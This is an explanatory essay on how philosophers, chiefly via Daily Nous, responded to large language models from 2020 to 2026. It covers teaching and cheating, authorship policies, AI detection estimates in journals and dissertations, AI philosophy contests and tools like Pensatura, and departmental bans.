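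Graham Clay went further than Weinberg. In a paper they were writing, he and Caleb Ontiveros argued that philosophers have an obligation to use AI, theorize about it and help develop it. Clay listed six types of tool: for recommending reading, summarizing existing work, relating positions to one another, simulating a philosopher, translating ordinary language into formal logic, and reasoning. Sophi was a tool for relating positions. Clay also cited a survey in which AI experts gave, on average, a 50% chance that AI would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061, and a 10% chance that it would do so by 2025.

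Clay and Ontiveros made their case in a Daily Nous guest post that July and in a 2023 article in *Metaphilosophy*. In *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, Clay (2026) recalls that the article became much easier to publish after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In both pieces they set aside systems that could do substantial philosophical work by themselves, because they thought these were further off. Clay now thinks they were too cautious, and he and Ontiveros are building such a system, Pensatura.

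Some philosophers doubted that any such tool could make philosophy better. In Daily Nous' *Two Cultures of Philosophy* (2022), Weinberg presented two opposed claims without choosing between them. One was that anyone who thinks AI could improve philosophy is mistaken about a central point of philosophy, and the other was that anyone who thinks it could *not* is mistaken about one. The topic came from a Twitter discussion of the difference between technology that improves human thinking and technology that makes it unnecessary. Sophi might do either, depending on whether a philosopher studies the routes or just copies out the top-ranked argument.

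### A shortage of attention

By late 2022 Weinberg was more concerned about the effects of LLMs on society. In *We're Not Ready for the AI on the Horizon*, published in Daily Nous, he argued that it was hard to believe society was prepared for LLMs, because nobody could foresee all their uses and even researchers knew little about what the models could do or how they did it.

His example of people trying to do better was a Stanford University project, Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. Its 50 researchers tested 30 prominent models under the same conditions. For 16 core uses, they measured accuracy and, wherever possible, six other qualities, including fairness, bias and toxicity. Before the project, developers and researchers had tested the average model on only 17.9% of these uses, which made comparison difficult. The project raised the figure to 96%. The philosopher Thomas Icard, a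 member of the team, worked mainly on evaluating the models' reasoning.

Weinberg thought that LLMs raised questions for nearly every area of philosophy, from logic to aesthetics, and that philosophers were giving them far less attention than they deserved. He based this on his impression rather than a count, and asked readers what they thought. One reader agreed that philosophers had not written a great deal, but named several who had, and pointed to active groups at Edinburgh and Oxford. The reader thought most of the early work was on ethics, particularly privacy and discrimination, and that the philosophy of language and epistemology lagged behind. This is more useful than saying that philosophers had written too little in general, and it fits Weinberg's complaint that people did not know what the models could do.

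Another commenter, Patrick O'Donnell, rejected the idea of evaluating LLMs' reasoning at all, arguing that such machines compute but do not reason. He added that they cannot be autonomous, because they exist only because of human work. Someone replied with a parody arguing that humans cannot be autonomous either, since they are the work of parents and teachers. The parody shows that having makers is not enough to rule out autonomy, but it does not address O'Donnell's claim about reasoning.

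### Student essays

In the GPT-3 post, Henry Shevlin of the University of Cambridge warned instructors that human plagiarism might soon be the least of their concerns. A reader predicted that essay companies would use such software to sell cheap essays good enough for a B, and recommended replacing take-home essays with work in class or on video. In 2022 Daily Nous published a guest post to start a conversation about teaching philosophy now that students could use LLMs. According to its introduction, the philosopher John Symons of the University of Kansas was among those who saw the models as an imminent threat to teaching and learning.

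ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, made this an everyday problem. "Teaching Philosophy in a World with ChatGPT" began with the advice that a whole course would be difficult to make cheatproof, but teachers could at least make cheating harder. Weinberg posted it again at the start of the next semester so that teachers could share what they were changing. In 2023 Daily Nous reported a challenge from AutomatED, Clay's newsletter for professors, to devise assignments that AI could not do. A guest post that year argued that ChatGPT should make philosophers better teachers, "not better cops".

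A teacher can combine these responses by setting more interesting essays and also holding an exam in class. But the next model may be able to complete an assignment that the current one cannot, and an exam cannot test whether a student can work on an argument for weeks. Weinberg later asked teachers how the semester had gone. He cited a survey from the end of the previous year in which 30% of college students had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, and he assumed the number had risen since.

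### Next-generation models and the question of authorship

By 24 March 2023, Weinberg had published a second group post, *Philosophers on Next-Generation Large Language Models*. He began it by recalling how unfamiliar most of the site's readers had been with GPT-3, and with LLMs in general, when the first appeared. Within weeks of this post, there were also discussions on the site about whether GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, had a form of general intelligence, and about a petition to pause the training of more powerful models for at least six months.

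The moral status of AI also received more attention. In 2020 Askell had suggested that philosophers might ask what would count as a sign of sentience in a model, since asking too late might do much more harm than asking too early. In 2023 one guest post on Daily Nous argued that there are good reasons to think some existing AIs have wellbeing. Another proposed checking AI systems for indicators of consciousness drawn from leading scientific theories.

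Early in 2023 Weinberg asked readers what the norms should be for publishing philosophical work produced with the help of LLMs. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), whose standards many philosophy journals and publishers follow, then declared that a paper cannot list an AI tool as an author. Daily Nous reported this under the headline "COPE: AI Tools Aren't Authors. Philosophers: Not So Fast". The headline attributes the doubts to philosophers, so it is weak evidence of Weinberg's own view.

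COPE's main reason was that a tool cannot take responsibility for a paper. That is a good reason to require a human author, who can answer for mistakes and correct them. But readers also use the author list to find out whose ideas they are reading. If a model supplied the central argument and only a human was listed, readers would know who is accountable but would be misled about where the argument came from.

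## AI in philosophical research, publishing and teaching, 2024 to 2026

By the autumn of 2026, philosophy journals had to decide how to handle papers written with AI help. On 26 October, Weinberg listed the AI topics Daily Nous had covered: AI-written articles in peer-reviewed journals, AI-written referee reports, large numbers of AI-generated submissions, attempts to measure how good AI is at philosophy, and doctoral students using AI to write their dissertations. Daily Nous published at least nine posts about AI that month.

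In the comments on the Daily Nous post *Gpt could easily get a PhD on any philosophical topic* (2024), Rob Hughes shared a transcript of an OpenAI model doing poorly on variations of classic brainteasers, and maintained that such models were still very limited. Another commenter replied that the model had already solved a boat puzzle that Hughes had expected it to fail. A third thought that developers fix the models' answers to each puzzle once it goes viral, so only new puzzles are a fair test.

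### Journals and referees

The journal *Ethics* announced a policy on AI in December 2025. The next month, Nicolas Delon (2026) examined it on Leiter Reports in *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy*. Public choice theory explains institutions by the incentives of the people in them.

In *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* (2026), published on Daily Nous, Weinberg described an apparent case of AI use in refereeing. A well-known philosophy journal had rejected a paper by a doctoral student in the United States after one referee gave very detailed comments and suggested substantial revisions and the other suggested rejection. The student at first appreciated both reports. Weinberg also cited a 2024 study that attributed 7–17% of the sentences in reviews of computer science manuscripts to LLMs. One student's experience can't show how common the practice is in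 philosophy, and Weinberg wrote only that it "appears" to have spread there. He returned to AI in peer review on 28 September, two months after a post about AI-generated submissions flooding academic journals. The two problems may make each other worse, since more submissions mean more work for referees.

In August 2026 *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that its editors knew was mostly the work of Claude, Anthropic's LLM. Simon Goldstein of the University of Hong Kong supplied the thesis. In a guest post, *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, he compared his role to that of a heavy-handed supervisor writing with a doctoral student. He focused the topic, developed some of the arguments, edited some of the prose, corrected errors and approved the drafts. The article is therefore limited evidence of what Claude could do alone.

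Jason Brennan of Georgetown University, the journal's editor in chief, also called the article an experiment. Eleven days after Goldstein's post, Weinberg reported in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content* that the journal would no longer accept AI-authored work. Seth Lazar of Johns Hopkins University, an associate editor, had posted the new policy on X.

Goldstein had been open about Claude's role, so readers were not misled about where the article came from. A ban on openly AI-written work therefore needs a justification other than deception. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had suggested one in July, which Weinberg presented in Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026). Schwitzgebel argues that agreeing with a sentence takes much less thought than writing it, and that authors easily accept a word already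 on the page even if it is only roughly right. He also doubts that even experts know everything that guides their choice of words. They may approve an AI's sentence without realising that they would have worded it differently, and readers would have taken something different from their version.

If that is right, people can approve a draft that does not faithfully record what they think. But the same seems true, to a lesser degree, of passages written by a co-author or translator, which journals accept. Schwitzgebel himself did not want to reject all use of LLMs in philosophical writing.

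### How much AI writing there is

Editors who prohibit AI-authored papers also have to recognise them. Max Noichl of Utrecht University thinks that AI detectors were extremely unreliable about three years ago but that the best now work well on long enough English texts. In *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026), a guest post on Daily Nous, he estimated that 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. His sample of 11,957 papers also covered earlier years.

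Noichl used MELD, an open-source detector whose developers further trained a language model on texts of known origin. MELD scores a text by comparing each token (a word or part of a word) with stored prototypes of human writing and of writing by different families of AI. Noichl set the score above which a text counts as AI-assisted so that MELD flagged 1% of papers from 2021 and 2022, nearly all of which came out before ChatGPT. He could have used Pangram, a commercial detector with a reported false positive rate of one in 10,000, but it would have cost about $5 a paper.

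At a 1% rate, false positives would account for only about one of the twelve percentage points, provided human prose has not drifted towards the style of chatbots since 2022. A bigger issue is that Noichl counted any text that seemed to have been written or processed by an AI model, so the 12% could include a paper that a philosopher wrote in Dutch and had an LLM translate, as well as one that an LLM wrote from scratch. He also warned that the figure depends on the detector and the threshold.

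Weinberg had obtained figures for dissertations a month earlier. Daniel Gross, Dror Shvadron and Hansen Zhang had found AI writing in 29% of the American science and engineering dissertations filed in 2026 and in none filed before 2023. Weinberg asked them to run a similar analysis for philosophy, and his department at South Carolina paid for it. Weinberg (2026) reported in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations* that the share in philosophy was 1.3% in 2024, 7.8% in 2025 and 11.1% so far in 2026.

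These percentages are rough. The team scored only the abstracts of dissertations, and counted an abstract if Pangram attributed more than 2% of its text to AI. They had analysed only about a quarter of the dissertations they expected for 2026. They also had difficulty identifying which dissertations were in philosophy. Their first search returned about four times too many, and a narrower one found only one dissertation from Stanford's philosophy department in ten years, which Weinberg recognised as a mistake. Even so, faulty records would not easily explain a rise from 1.3% to 7.8% in one year, unless the faults changed at the same time.

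Weinberg noted that the figures do not show how students used AI, and that some uses may be unobjectionable. In the sciences, Gross and colleagues found AI writing more often among students from non-English-speaking countries, which suggests that some of them used it for help with English. But Weinberg did not think that philosophers who object to AI writing should take comfort from their discipline's lower figure, because if other disciplines come to accept it, deans may ask why they should fund several years of writing that a student with AI could finish in months. He said that departments that want to prohibit or strictly limit AI in dissertations should try to do so now, before unrestricted use becomes normal.

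### Testing AI's philosophical ability

Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley of the National University of Singapore set up a contest to test the quality of AI-written philosophy, which these counts don't measure. Weinberg announced it on Daily Nous on 1 September in *Testing AI's Philosophical Writing with a Contest*. According to Goodsell and Thornley's *AI Philosophy Competition*, entrants could submit up to three original essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October. AI had to generate most of each essay, though some human guidance was allowed, and entrants had to report how they had produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Kenny Easwaran. The three main prizes are $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, and there is a further $5,000 for creative methods.

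Goodsell and Thornley plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027. The essays should show what AI can produce when people try hard to get good philosophy from it. They will provide less evidence of how AI compares with human philosophers, because the announced rules do not provide for human essays that the judges could compare blind with the AI essays. One reader of the announcement predicted that the winning methods would mostly fix weaknesses that AI companies would soon remove anyway.

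An AI agent called Clips also e-mailed Weinberg about the contest. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) describes this as the first time an AI agent had asked him for help with a problem. Clips had generated an essay of about 2,300 words and was trying to enter it. Goodsell and Thornley allow autonomous agents to enter, but only with a human custodian who gives a real name and e-mail address. The custodian can handle the submission without counting as the essay's author.

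On 25 September Daily Nous covered a new study of AI's philosophical skills, which Weinberg's October summary mentions together with the contest. A month later, in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, Weinberg (2026) discussed a different study, in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. The researchers interviewed the scholars about AI and had them rate philosophical answers without knowing who or what had written them. In the interviews, the scholars went from resisting AI to accepting it as an instrument, and then to a principled critique of it. They came to recognise its formal competence, but drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. In the blind ratings, however, they credited AI answers with the kinds of originality people usually associate with human philosophers.

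Weinberg suggested that the scholars might have been defensively changing their standards, or that the study might have led them to think harder about what philosophy is, which was the interpretation Meng and colleagues preferred. He thought it was perhaps a little of both. The scholars may have been less inconsistent than the first interpretation implies, because someone who agrees with Shannon Vallor that understanding is a lifelong activity can call a text original and still deny that the system that produced it was doing philosophy. With 16 participants, the study is better at describing a pattern than at showing how widespread it is.

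### Weinberg's view in October 2026

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts containing 337 AI-generated results on open problems in mathematics. Weinberg (2026) then asked, in *Those OpenAI Math Results*, whether philosophy could face the same upheaval, and considered the reply that philosophy is safe because nobody can solve its problems.

He found this reply too pessimistic because some philosophical problems have solutions, at least in principle: whether an argument is valid, what a belief implies, or which theory of one thing fits best with a given theory of another and with current science. He also found it too optimistic, since he thought a future AI would quite likely be able to answer such questions, including some with too many variables for a human mind to track. He added that most of the "solutions" philosophers offer are really conclusions that follow if we accept certain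 assumptions, and he expected AI to be good at that kind of reasoning.

Philosophers would still have to decide which assumptions to accept. On Weinberg's account of justice, people learn this partly by living under different principles, which a machine that traces implications cannot do for them.

A week later, in *The Future Currency of Achievement in Human Philosophy*, Weinberg (2026) wrote that, to his knowledge, AI was not yet producing excellent philosophical work, at least not as articles or books. He suspected that one of its particular strengths would be complex, customizable inference mapping, similar to his imaginary program Sophi, and that an application might be the best format for it. If so, an essay contest could understate what AI can do for philosophy.

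Weinberg then asked how philosophers should recognise human achievement if AI comes to write excellent philosophy. He was responding to Jonathan Weisberg of the University of Toronto, a co-founder of the journal *Ergo*, who would not mind if LLMs destroyed the journal system. Weisberg thinks that AI with a little human guidance can already produce, in a few hours, the kind of paper that makes up 95% of what philosophers publish. He built his career on being able to write such papers but doesn't mourn that skill. He thinks journals waste years of authors' time through slow decisions and lazy referees, and in return mainly give deans a quick way to assess people. In his view, philosophers could go on reading, writing and sharing their work without journals.

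Weinberg replied that philosophers, as well as deans, need to judge philosophers' work when they hire, promote, award grants, choose collaborators or decide whom to read. With only one measure, they might fall back on the prestige of a person's institution. He considered a proposal by the mathematician Wes Pegden for "deep talks", in which a speaker presents a paper, whoever or whatever wrote it, and agrees to reconstruct any detail of the proof on the spot without help. Weinberg thought most philosophers would agree that they need some measure of excellence but was unsure they would choose this one. It does seem a poor fit for philosophy, because a speaker could reconstruct every step of an argument and still have no idea whether its premises are worth believing.

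### Capital, Pensatura and Kaufman's objections

In a guest post, *AI for Philosophy* (2026), David Strohmaier, a philosopher and computer scientist at the University of Cambridge, predicts that philosophy will become capital-intensive, with AI systems driving much of the research, and he welcomes this change. He concedes that AI prose is often atrocious and that models tend to dwell on minor technical points. He knows of no well-documented case in which AI has solved a philosophical problem.

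Strohmaier's optimism about AI depends on scale. A question in metaphysics may depend on semantics, epistemology and physics, and no human can follow all the connections. AI agents could find the relevant claims, formalise published theories in large numbers and search for counterexamples. This work requires only the limited inventiveness that AI has already shown, for instance in finding a new algorithm for multiplying matrices, and it doesn't require AI to write well. Spending more on computing gives better results because agents can always try another counterexample. Strohmaier thinks this will work best in fields such as decision theory and formal epistemology, where a machine can check the answers. In other fields, he expects AI to show which positions can be held together in a rational equilibrium. If he is right, a philosopher's results would depend far more than they do now on how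 much computing their institution can afford.

Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, a system that divides a philosophical question into the tasks of investigating sources, developing arguments, examining objections and constructing an answer. It keeps the results so that later inquiries can build on or challenge them. Each recorded argument lists its premises and states how they support the conclusion, and that statement is also open to objection. The prototype uses the proof assistant Lean to check formalised arguments, though Lean can only confirm that a conclusion follows from the premises, not that the premises are true. Clay says the system now uses around 2 billion tokens a day and expects that to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027.

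Clay wants to offer "philosophy on demand" to people facing decisions. In his example, a research system has helped to design its own tests, and the AI laboratory that runs it must decide how far to trust it with decisions. So far, Pensatura deals only with philosophical questions about AI research, but Clay and Ontiveros intend to extend it.

Weinberg said in his introduction to Clay's post that he was ambivalent about the project. He doubted its answer-centred conception of philosophy, and he worried about the drive for "philosophical efficiency" and about what such technology might one day replace. He still thought Pensatura would be fascinating and philosophically important if it came close to working. His doubt about focusing on answers is a little surprising, since in 2015 he had imagined philosophers finishing their work by answering all their questions satisfactorily. He may have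 changed his mind, or he may think answers matter but are not the only point of philosophy.

Daniel Kaufman, who had stopped commenting on Daily Nous after his quarrel with Weinberg, rejects outright the answer-based conception, on which philosophy exists to accumulate truths and it does not matter how anyone reaches them. In *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, published on Leiter Reports, Kaufman (2026) argues that philosophers have disagreed about every significant subject for millennia and that refuted theories keep coming back. He sees philosophy as closer to literature, an expression of a particular person's outlook and history, so where an idea comes from matters a great deal. He adds that subjects such as beauty and virtue presuppose human feelings and perceptions that an LLM lacks. He also regards philosophy as a conversation, and objects that philosophers in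 some of the best-staffed departments seem to prefer being alone with a chatbot.

Several readers disputed his history. One pointed out that whether matter consists of atoms was a philosophical question until people made progress on it and it became part of science, so the questions left in philosophy are naturally the unsettled ones. Others objected to his claim that functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, was a "dead letter" until AI revived it. Galen Strawson liked the post but denied that endless disagreement is a virtue of philosophy. A. B. Jimenez-Cordero suggested that philosophy accumulates results even where it does not accumulate truths, because philosophers learn which arguments fail and why. Much of that work consists of testing claims against one objection after another, which AI may come to do better than people. Weinberg expects something similar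 from inference mapping.

Weinberg partly shares Kaufman's point about conversation, which is harder to answer. In *On the Use of AI in Comments*, published on Daily Nous, he called discussion on the site a social enterprise that depends on what people expect of those they are talking to. Commenters may quote AI text to discuss it, or use AI to translate or lightly edit their own writing, but they must say so and name the tool.

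In February 2026 Weinberg published a guest post about PhilLit, an AI tool built by two philosophers to review philosophical literature. ChatGPT then predicted how readers would respond, and Weinberg shared its observations about philosophers and AI in the Daily Nous post *An AI Analyzes Philosophers' Discussion of AI*. He did not find the observations "earth-shattering", but thought philosophers would recognise themselves in them.

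### Departments and institutions

Philosophers became gloomier about teaching after ChatGPT appeared. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) cites Daily Nous discussions in which Troy Jollimore described a classroom where trust had disappeared and Regina Rini expected "a miserable war of attrition" between instructors and students. In 2026 Weinberg asked readers whether their departments had AI policies, after philosophers at the University of Edinburgh adopted one for students.

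Weinberg (2026) reported in *Philosophy Department Bans AI Use* on 16 November that the philosophers at Trinity College in Hartford, Connecticut, had gone much further. They had voted unanimously to forbid any deliberate use of AI in philosophy courses, including for summarising readings, brainstorming, editing and compiling bibliographies. They said that philosophy cultivates the abilities to think, read, write, speak, reason and live ethically, and that AI undermines all of these. Shane Ewegen, a professor there, told the student newspaper that they also wanted to avoid having six contradictory policies. When Weinberg asked whether the ban covered the faculty, Ewegen replied that it currently did, since none of them used AI or wanted to, but that they would invite any new colleague to help revise it.

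One commenter thought the ban unenforceable. Others replied that it still makes the department's expectations clear, gives the department grounds to act when evidence turns up, and may lead students to adopt the norm as their own. These replies are fair, but a rule that depends on students' goodwill burdens honest students most, including those who would have used AI only for a bibliography.

Other institutions were funding the study of AI. In *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives*, Weinberg (2026) reported a $5.3 million donation to the London School of Economics for a research group focused mainly on the largest challenges of transformative AI, and a new project on artificial consciousness at the University of Toronto. He presented both as news and gave no view of his own there on AI consciousness, extinction risk, safety or regulation. In *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*,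 Weinberg (2026) announced an annual volume and conference, with Lazar as editor. Lazar thinks philosophers take too little part in the debate about AI, partly because those who work on it have lacked a real community.

If one journal prohibits AI-written papers and its rivals do not, authors can send them elsewhere. The Marc Sanders Foundation hopes that the profession will agree on a coordinated response, and is paying for a conference at New York University on 3 and 4 April 2027. Weinberg introduced the conference in his October summary by asking whether such coordination is desirable and possible. The editors in chief of *Mind*, *Noûs*, the *Philosophical Review*, *Ethics* and *Philosophy & Public Affairs* have confirmed that they will attend, as have representatives of the American Philosophical Association and of several academic presses. Legal scholars will also attend to advise on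 AI and copyright. Barry Lam, the foundation's associate director, plans mostly panel discussions and few talks, and has invited philosophers with original data on these questions to apply.
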